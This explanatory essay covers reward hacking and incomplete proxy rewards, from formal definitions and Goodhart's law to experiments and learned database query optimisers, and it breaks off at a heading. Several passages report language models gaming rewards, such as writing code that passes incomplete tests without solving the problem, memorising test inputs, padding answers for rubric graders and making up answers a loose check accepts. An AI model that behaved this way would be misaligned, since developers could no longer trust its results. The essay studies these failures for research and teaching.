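The reward for two rooms is imperfect, but an owner with a careless robot would still welcome it. Skalse and colleagues' definition puts it in the same class as the reward for the attic alone. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition separates the two, which is closer to how people use the word "hacking", but the result depends on the choice of base policy. A weak base policy can make the test too lenient. On the shop's purchases query, the bushy plan produces 5.0 million rows, while an untrained learner that picks its joins at random averages 5.8 million. P passes the test with that learner as the base policy, even though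 a plan with 11,000 rows was available.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the base policy can also be too good, in which case doing worse than it may not be harmful. A single threshold also doesn't measure severity, so a policy that falls just short of the base policy gets the same label as a disastrous one. They propose measuring performance against two reference points. The *baseline value* is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the *orthogonal value* is the value of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the baseline. Replacing a carefully built city in the video game Minecraft with random blocks would lower the result to the orthogonal value. The proposal defines catastrophe rather than reward hacking, but a similar scale would distinguish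 the plan that takes 455 times as long from the one that takes 1.4 times as long.

Developers often look for a point in training where the proxy return keeps rising while the true return starts to fall, which is easier to observe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats this as a useful signal but not a full definition. A learner may exploit the reward from the beginning, so the true return has no earlier peak to fall from, or it may find a trick that raises the score without affecting the quality of its work.

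### Other ways for a learner to go wrong

A learner can behave badly for reasons other than an incomplete reward. This table uses the boat race to show the differences. Only the first row describes a real event; the others are hypothetical.

| Kind of failure | What the reward is for | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reward | Hitting targets | Circles in the lagoon and gets a high score |
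| Reward tampering | Finishing the race | Uses a bug in the game to overwrite the stored score |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Finishing the race | Learns to follow a line of buoys, then follows them off a new course |
| Incompetence | Finishing the race | Keeps hitting the harbour wall |

An *incomplete reward* leaves out, or gives too little weight to, something the intended objective depends on. This definition covers many of the ways a proxy can be wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats Pan and colleagues' classification of proxy errors into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. An ontological error substitutes one measure of an idea for another, such as rewarding speed when the goal is smooth traffic. A scope error measures the right thing over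 too small an area or too short a time. Any of the three can leave the learner with too little reason to avoid some kind of harm.

In *reward tampering*, the learner raises the recorded reward by interfering with the process that computes it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly exclude cases in which an agent merely games a reward function. In one of their examples of tampering, a capable agent could set its own score by exploiting a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that gaming calls for a more accurate reward, while tampering may call for more secure software and hardware. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function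 could in principle penalise tampering whose effects show up in the state.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow an expert bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one. It still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it lost reward at one sphere after another. The training reward had never favoured following a bot for its own sake, but following the expert during training had meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

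*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The reward function was the same throughout, so the fault lay in the range of situations the agent had trained on.

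*Incompetence* is a failure to do well even by the reward used in training. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. They reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for a model that could have done the intended task in the new situation, so this case does not count. A learner can also be incompetent from the start because it explores too little or because rewards are so rare that it seldom finds one. A join-order learner that never tried an efficient plan would be incompetent in this sense, whatever its reward.

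These failures can also combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a learner with an incomplete reward may also misgeneralise, and that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The latter view makes sense if tampering becomes possible only after training, because until then a policy aimed at the task and one aimed at the recorded reward may behave identically. Telling the causes apart in practice takes experiments on the reward and the learner.

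### What people call reward hacking

The vocabulary is unsettled. Even Skalse and colleagues' paper has two names: the conference proceedings list it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

Many researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the latter as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the training environment as part of the specification, so their definition covers a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking, even though it exploited faulty physics rather than a badly chosen reward. The definition also covers reward tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates the two terms as well, but it separates flawed rewards, which call for a new reward, from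 environments with too few constraints, which call for fixing the environment, and it describes the boundary between them as fuzzy.

Other authors use "reward hacking" as the narrower term. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and says that "reward hacking" emphasises exploiting the reward signal or the mechanism that evaluates the work.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether there has to be a reward at all. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under some evaluation function. In one of their tests, a language model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model has information that a loose check will accept any answer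 in the right format. If it makes up an answer without mentioning the missing description, that counts as gaming, even though the model receives no reward because the test takes place after training.

In the discussion thread *steve2152's Shortform*, Steven Byrnes objects to using "reward hacking" for behaviour such as a deployed model deleting a test that its code should pass. Byrnes argues that the boat did collect a high reward, but that it is not clear what objective gives the deployed model a high score. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes reward hacking in the strict sense as a property of a model, the reward used to train it, and the true reward together, so watching the model alone cannot establish that it is reward hacking in this sense.

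METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense. In a footnote quoted in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, it says that cheating in its tests is evidence that a model learned to cheat for reward in training. That inference is reasonable when the tests resemble the training tasks, but the cheating could have another cause, and attributing it to the reward function requires knowing what that function was.

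### When the intention is unclear

All these definitions compare behaviour with what the designer intended, but designers do not always know exactly what they intend. Krakovna and colleagues contrast two unplanned solutions. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that no expert expected and that turned out to be pivotal, now famous as Move 37. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the welcome ones from the unwelcome.

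Whether a reward function counts as failing can also depend on why someone built the system. The flipped block is a failure for anyone who wants a stack of blocks, but it is a success if the experiment tests whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given score.

Sometimes the designer has never had to decide which of two goals the reward function should capture. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward fits both goals.

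Marklund and colleagues include this kind of doubt in their mathematical model. They assume that designers could write down their preferences given enough time, but that the designers are uncertain beforehand which reward function would represent those preferences. They call this *specification uncertainty* and judge an agent by its average return over the possible true rewards. This method works only if the designer can say which rewards are possible and how likely each one is.

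Whether a reward function counts as failing also depends on how much the designer's intention covers. If the true reward includes everything the designer cares about, then by Skalse and colleagues' theorem a reward for one narrow task will practically always be hackable. Few people would accept every possible side effect, but a designer who did, and who intended only the narrow task, could write a reward that matched that intention exactly.

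Often we can identify a failure even when the intended goal is vague. A boat that never finishes has failed at racing, however we define the goal. The bushy plan for the purchases query takes longer and also does more work, so the shop can reject P without deciding whether it cares about time or work. But the yellow gem case has no answer until somebody decides whether the intended goal was the colour or the shape.

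## Why can leaving one thing out of a reward do so much harm?

The shop's reward left out only the number of rows, yet the plan with the highest reward for the purchases query took 455 times as long as necessary. When a learner can give up something the reward omits to get more of something it counts, it will do so, and this does more damage than if it had ended up with a middling number of rows. On the purchases query, the only way to reach P = 2 is to join Lines with Products without using the customer selection. The learner gains one point by giving up the selection, and because the reward doesn't count rows, it would do the same if this added five billion rows instead of five million.

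### Several goals and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe this kind of trade in a general model. A person wants a robot to improve the world. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and each one measures something the person cares about. The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
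- The attributes compete for resources. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches this limit, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and it rises with each of them.
- The robot changes the world gradually and, given enough time, pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

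Any optimisation method that meets the last condition will do.

The first result is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed part of the shared budget to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

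This happens however much the person values the omitted attribute. It need not be a disaster, though, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second result says when it is one. Choose any level of utility u, however low. The robot will eventually push utility down to u or below, whichever incomplete proxy it has, under two conditions:

1. For every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
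2. An omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The argument starts from all the possible states with utility of at least u. The first condition guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. Shifting a little of that state's omitted attribute to an attribute in the proxy gives a new state with a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum must eventually pass the first state's score, and by then utility has fallen below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy without this collapse.

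### A budget of 10

Suppose, for example, that two attributes, a and b, share a budget of 10. The person's utility is ln a + ln b, but the robot's proxy for it is a alone. The logarithms give diminishing returns, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 8. The robot starts at a = 1 and moves the budget from b to a.

| a (the proxy) | b | Utility | Utility gained per extra unit of a |
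|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 | −0.19 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | −0.89 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −9.9 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −99.9 |

The last column is 1/a − 1/b. Losing some b does little harm at the start, when b is plentiful, but each further loss does more harm as b becomes scarce. The proxy gives every unit of a the same value throughout.

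Up to a = 5, the proxy and the utility rise together. A designer who measured both at every step would have seen only improvement, so early gains do not show that a proxy is sound. By a = 9, the robot has undone all the gains. The final stretch raises the proxy by only 11% but lowers utility by 4.5 units, more than four times what the robot had gained by a = 5.

The outcome depends on these assumptions. If b could not fall below 2, the robot would stop at a = 8 with a utility of 2.77, still higher than at the start. If utility were a + b, it would be 10 at every point, so the omission would do no harm.

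Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the four attributes start at the invented values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the site shifts resources evenly towards the first two, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculation, utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy included.

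Economists found a similar problem with employees. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure, as *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) recounts. Wang and Huang apply this to AI systems and prove that even a learner that also cares to some extent about the true objective will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation omits.

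The loss from underweighting an attribute may be small. In the two-attribute case, a learner that gives b half its proper weight chooses a = 6.67 and gets a utility of 3.10, where the maximum is 3.22. If it gives b a tenth of its proper weight, it chooses a = 9.09 and utility drops to 2.11. Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, but in their proof they compare the learner with the best possible allocation, so the result covers trivial losses as well as serious ones.

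They also argue that omissions multiply when an AI system can use more tools, because the tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. If designers cannot add checks that quickly, the share of interactions they cover will shrink towards zero. But they assume that every interaction needs its own check, whereas one test of the finished work can cover many interactions at once.

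### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this pattern is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming for it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law the more general form stated above.

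Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much harm to expect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers the options that score above some threshold on the measure, and distinguishes outcomes by how the goal changes among them as the threshold rises. In the best case, the goal rises to its maximum, while in the *strong* form of the law it falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the *weak* form, in which the link between measure and goal fades until further optimisation is useless. The outcome depends partly on how common huge errors in the measure are compared with outstanding results on the goal.

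Suppose a database chooses among plans whose true merit is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each plan's score equals its merit, except that one plan in 1,000 has its score inflated by a huge amount that varies widely from plan to plan. The database takes a random sample of plans and picks the one with the highest score.

| Plans compared | Average merit of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 |
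| 100 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 |

Comparing more plans helps until the search is large enough to include plans with faulty scores. With 10,000 plans, the chosen plan is no better than one picked at random, which is the weak form of the law. If the faults occurred mainly in bad plans, the chosen plan would be worse than a random one.

More search can sometimes reduce the harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a common technique in which a language model produces several answers and a proxy reward is used to pick the best. The true reward fell from the start in some tests, but in others it dipped and then recovered as the number of answers grew. The database would show a similar recovery if every faulty score were inflated by the same amount. Average merit would fall to 7.4 with 1,000 plans but return to 9.0 with 10,000, because the larger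 search would find about ten plans with faulty scores and choose the best of them. The recovery in the language model tests may have had a different cause.

### What happened when researchers made learners stronger

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the classic experiment on optimisation strength. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, covering the three types of error they classify: wrong weights, the wrong concept (an ontological error) and the wrong scope. In the traffic tasks, the true reward favours short commutes and discourages acceleration because it adds to carbon emissions.

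The main test varied the size of the learner's neural network. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
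| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
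| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The proxy that rewarded speed instead of commute time led self-driving cars to block the on-ramp, a result Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced. Cars controlled by small networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, but those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. A hypothetical example shows why stopping increases the reward. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If that car merges, everyone slows to 28 metres per second. If it stays stopped, its passenger never gets to work, but the other 19 cars continue at 30 and the average over all 20 is 28.5, so the reward is higher.

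Pan and colleagues call this sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. In the two-attribute case, utility changes smoothly, but merging and refusing to merge are different behaviours with little in between. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen reasonable driving and would not have found the problem by extrapolating from those results.

Network size is an imperfect measure of ability, so the researchers also varied the learner's control, information and training time. When they let the cars control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Wider COVID-19 testing, which gave the learner better information, had a similar but smaller effect. Longer training in Riverraid raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. The Riverraid proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, and it had looked harmless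 when they varied only network size.

Checking the correlation between the two rewards would have caught few of these failures, because it was positive in most cases, often strongly so, both early in training and at the end. Among the environments tested, only the merging task with speed as the proxy had a negative correlation.

Some of the failures are debatable. With the COVID-19 proxy, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy. It counts as a failure here only because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before the danger is visible. In the insulin test, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues'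 version of the test instead treated health as the true objective.

In one Riverraid test, by contrast, greater ability mostly helped. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

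### Do larger models still do worse?

Pan and colleagues trained small networks in simulators. Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on language models, with mixed results on the effect of model size.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. A program could pass without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their crudest reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had one language model grade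 another's medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria (a rubric). Three stronger models then checked the grades.

| Study | What counts as exploitation | Result by model size, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Programs that pass the incomplete tests but fail the full ones | 8% at 1.5, 48% at 7, 65% at 14 |
| Yao and colleagues | Answers that a stronger model judges to be reward hacking | 42.6% at 2, 33.2% at 4, 19.1% at 8, 18.3% at 32 |
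| Mahmoud and colleagues | Newly met medical criteria that all three stronger models reject | Rises from about 39% to about 64% in training at 7, 14 and 32 |

The percentages measure different things, so only the trend within each row matters. The trends may differ because greater ability helps a model both to do the task and to find a way around it. Cheating on the programming tests took some skill, which the smallest model may have lacked. Any model can refuse to answer a question, so in the image test a larger model's main advantage may have been in answering properly. The largest model's answers in that test were still worse than before the reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

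*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of AI evaluation, warns against inferring a general effect of model size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It cites a closer comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning. In a test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

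The evidence on longer training is more consistent. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader, medical performance on an independent benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The two-attribute case shows the same rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests this happens because a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation leads to unusual outputs that the reward was never fitted to score.

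Longer training does not always end this way. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 testbed for reward hacking, includes models that an earlier round of training had primed to cheat. Most of its models learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two peaked above 80%, but Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, with a strong grader, exploitation in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

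But a strong grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The answers had become more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Completeness trades off against concision, as a does against b, because adding claims makes an answer longer and gives it more chances to be wrong. The evidence for this trade-off is only correlational.

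Optimisation can also happen after training, when a model keeps revising its work to raise a score. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none closed the gap between its visible and hidden test scores, and letting the agents search for longer did not reliably reduce it. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Some of the gap may reflect incompetence, since combining features is harder than building them separately. But at least one agent clearly exploited the tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test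 inputs.

### When does an omission do no harm?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that stronger optimisation does not always hurt the goal. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

An omission is harmless if the learner cannot change the omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if every omitted attribute stays fixed, a suitable proxy for the others will rise exactly when true utility rises. Suppose the two-attribute case starts at a = 1 and b = 4, with half the budget unused. A robot that has to leave b alone will raise a to 6, which increases utility from 1.39 to 3.18, close to the maximum of 3.22. In practice, it is difficult to keep a large and partly unknown set of attributes fixed.

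The omitted attribute can also change without competing. On the shop's recall query, the plan with the highest P is also the cheapest, so the learner gives up nothing by maximising P.

Even when attributes compete, small steps can be safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any sufficiently small increase in the proxy is an improvement if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of budget and the robot never wastes resources. In the two-attribute case, rewarding a increases utility until a = 5. A robot that could waste resources might destroy large amounts of b for a tiny gain in a, doing harm at the first step.

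Developers of language models often limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from its starting policy. The learner then maximises

expected proxy reward − λ × distance from the starting policy

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/λ), where R is its proxy reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the proxy scores it 10 points higher than every other answer. With λ = 2, the new model gives that answer 0.015% of the time. With λ = 1, it does so 2.2% of the time, and with λ = 0.5, 99.8% of the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result: as the penalty shrinks, the effect of using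 a proxy grows exponentially. A modest change in λ can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour, even with the same model and the same reward.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions, a highly capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its reward function contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One condition, a strong assumption, is that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of most others. They also prove that a proxy reward with very little information can still make things better if the agent's optimisation is limited by the right amount, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but not how to find them without some knowledge of the true reward.

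The designer can also restrict which policies are available. Suppose the shop's database rejects any plan that would produce more than 20,000 rows, and the learner maximises P over the rest. Only the customers-first plan remains for the purchases query. Three plans remain for the recall query, and the one with the highest P is the bushy plan, which also takes the least work to run. The learner now makes the best choice for both queries, although P still doesn't include row counts. This works only if the database estimates row counts correctly, and no single limit suits every query. If someone asks for the purchases of all 100,000 customers, every plan exceeds 20,000 rows, so the database rejects them all.

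## What have real query optimisers been rewarded for?

The shop's reward is invented, but since 2018 database researchers have trained optimisers on several real ones: a cost model's estimate, measured running time, running time relative to an existing optimiser's, and the true number of rows. All are much closer than P to what users want, but each leaves something out.

### The cost model's estimate

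Marcus and Papaemmanouil named their 2018 system ReJOIN. It received no reward until it had finished a plan, and then received

reward = 1 / estimated cost of the plan

where the estimate came from PostgreSQL's cost model. They trained ReJOIN on 103 queries from the Join Order Benchmark, picking one at random for each episode. It took about 8,000 episodes to catch up with PostgreSQL. After 10,000, its plans for ten other queries had estimated costs 20% lower than PostgreSQL's on average, and the worst was only 2% higher. When the researchers ran these plans, every one was at least as fast as PostgreSQL's. On this small test, the proxy did its job.

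Krishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Join Queries With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar system called DQ. After each join, DQ receives a reward equal to the negative of that join's estimated cost. It can also learn from the partial plans that a conventional optimiser considers and rejects, so it needed only about 80 training queries to compete with PostgreSQL. Its plans ran 14% faster on average.

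Krishnan and colleagues then changed the cost model and trained DQ again. The table shows the average cost of the resulting plans, where 1 is the cost of the best plan of any shape.

| What the cost model assumes | Best left-deep plan | DQ's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data in memory, with cheap index lookups | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| Limited memory, so large joins spill to disk | 7.31 | 1.68 |
| Joins can reuse lookup tables that earlier joins built | 4.21 | 1.91 |

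A fixed preference for left-deep plans works well under the first cost model and badly under the other two. DQ did reasonably well under all three because it learned to choose the plans that the current cost model scored best, including some bushy ones. But the same training would also fit DQ to an inaccurate cost model.

*Neo* (2019), which describes a later learned optimiser, gives an example of a wrong estimate. A query looks for romance films with "love" among their keywords. PostgreSQL assumes, as usual, that the two conditions are independent, so it estimates that about one row will match, but 11,128 do. It therefore chooses nested loop joins, which search one input again for every row of the other. This is sensible for one row but slow for 11,000, and Neo's plan, which used hash joins, ran 60% faster. A reward based on PostgreSQL's estimate would have favoured the slower plan. Such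 a reward makes estimation errors part of the objective, and further training makes the learner better at finding plans that only look fast.

Krishnan and colleagues tested this on only one query, which they chose because PostgreSQL's cost model was especially inaccurate for it. PostgreSQL's own plan took 70.0 seconds and DQ's took 60.1. They then retrained only the last layer of DQ's neural network, using measured running times from about 100 other queries, and the new plan took 20.3 seconds. The rest of the network was unchanged, so DQ had probably already learned most of what it needed to find a fast plan.

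### One divided by the cost

ReJOIN and DQ both learned from cost estimates, but with different objectives. DQ's reward falls by the same amount for every extra unit of cost. ReJOIN's reward is the reciprocal of the cost, so an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it a thousand times as much as an increase from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000.

For a single query, this doesn't change which plan is best. It can matter when the learner cannot tell two queries apart. ReJOIN's description of a query recorded which columns had filters, but not how many rows passed them. Suppose the shop runs two queries that select 100 customers and also filter the products. One filter keeps the 10 recalled products, and the other happens to keep all 20,000. The two queries look identical to ReJOIN, so it has to use the same policy for both. If the cost estimates equal the true row counts, the choice looks like this:

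| Plan | Cost with 10 products | Cost with all products | Average cost | Average of 10,000 ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers-first | 6,000 | 11,000 | 8,500 | 1.29 |
| Bushy | 3,500 | 5,006,000 | 2,504,750 | 1.43 |

The reciprocal favours the bushy plan, although that plan's average cost is almost 300 times as high. The learner gains more reward by saving 2,500 rows on a low-cost query than it loses by adding five million rows to a high-cost one. Marcus and Papaemmanouil's results show no failure of this kind, but one could easily go undetected in only ten queries.

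### Why not just time the query?

If users care about running time, the obvious reward is running time itself. Marcus and Papaemmanouil (2019), in *Towards a Hands-Free Query Optimizer through Deep Learning*, agree that this would be better than using a cost model. They say a cost model "kicks the can down the road", because engineers then have to tune it instead of the optimiser.

Timing a bad plan can take hours, and an untrained learner mostly produces bad plans. When ReJOIN was rewarded for running time, its first plans could not finish in any reasonable time. Marcus's December 2025 retrospective, *Neo, 6 years and 600 citations later*, contrasts this with Pac-Man, where a bad player soon meets a ghost and can start again. Researchers can also run many copies of a video game on one machine, whereas queries that share a machine slow each other down and distort the measurements.

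Stopping slow queries at a time limit removes information from the reward. "Neo: A Learned Query Optimizer" describes an attempt to stop every query after a limit such as five minutes. A plan that would have taken seven minutes then received the same reward as one that would have taken a week, so the learner couldn't discover that the first was an improvement. The limit didn't change which plan had the highest reward, but it made that plan harder to find. After more than three weeks of training, the learner's plans were still worse than those of a version that started by learning from PostgreSQL.

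Marcus and Papaemmanouil mention the further difficulty that running time is not a sum over joins. A learner gets the measurement only at the end, and if two joins ran in parallel, their times don't add up to the total. For the shop, this would be an advantage. When a query covers every customer, the customers-first and bushy plans produce the same number of rows, but the bushy plan is slightly faster on two processors. A reward based on running time would credit the bushy plan for that speed and penalise it heavily when the query covers only 100 customers.

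A designer who rewards speed directly therefore doesn't need a permanent bonus for parallelism. A temporary bonus might still help if the learner never tries parallel plans. Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5 a bonus for this reason and then phased it out.

Neo avoids the worst of the early training by starting with demonstrations. PostgreSQL plans each training query, the database runs the plan, and a neural network learns to predict the best running time each partial plan could lead to. Neo then uses these predictions to search for a plan, runs it, adds the result to its data and trains again. After 100 rounds, its plans for unseen queries from the Join Order Benchmark took 60% as long on average as PostgreSQL's. Neo also matched or beat two commercial optimisers on two of the three query sets tested.

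### The slowest one per cent

Neo's objective used query delay, the quantity users care about, measured on the real database. It did not account for how the delays were spread across queries.

An expected return is an average, so a learner trained on running time tries to reduce the mean. Suppose a database runs 1,000 queries, and the learner finds a change that saves 6 seconds on each of 980 queries but adds 3 minutes to each of the 20 slowest. Total running time falls by 5,880 − 3,600 = 2,280 seconds, or about 2.3 seconds per query, so the objective favours the change. But the *99th percentile*, the time within which 99% of queries finish, rises by 3 minutes.

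According to Marcus, Neo would add a few minutes to query time at the 99th percentile to take a few seconds off the mean. In real systems the slowest queries tend to matter more than the average, so a change that looks excellent in a paper can be unacceptable in practice. This is the clearest case of an incomplete reward in published work on join ordering, because one of Neo's designers has said what the reward left out. His account is a recollection, not a measurement, and the slowdown that *Neo* singles out is much smaller, at 8.5 seconds on one query.

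The developers also trained Neo on a different objective: the running time of each plan divided by the running time of PostgreSQL's plan for the same query. The learner and the queries were the same, but the results changed:

| Objective | Time saved over the whole benchmark | Queries slower than with PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time | Nearly 500 seconds | A few, including one by 8.5 seconds |
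| Running time relative to PostgreSQL's | 289 seconds | One, by 0.043 seconds |

Sparing those few queries reduced the total time saved by about 200 seconds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is waiting for which query. The relative objective is also incomplete, because it treats a slowdown from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds the same as one from 100 to 200 seconds.

These trade-offs came from imperfect prediction as well as from the reward. Neo plans each query separately, so a learner that predicted running times perfectly could choose the fastest plan for every query, minimising both the mean and the 99th percentile. A real learner has to generalise from limited data, so an adjustment that speeds up most queries may slow down a few that look similar. The objective determines which queries it slows down.

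Marcus's second regret about Neo concerns *regressions*, queries that suddenly become slower. Neo learned by occasionally trying unfamiliar plans on incoming queries, and database engineers do not want to be woken at night because the optimiser was experimenting. A penalty for regressions wouldn't fully solve this, since the learner has to run an unfamiliar plan before it can receive the penalty.

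### How Bao limits the damage

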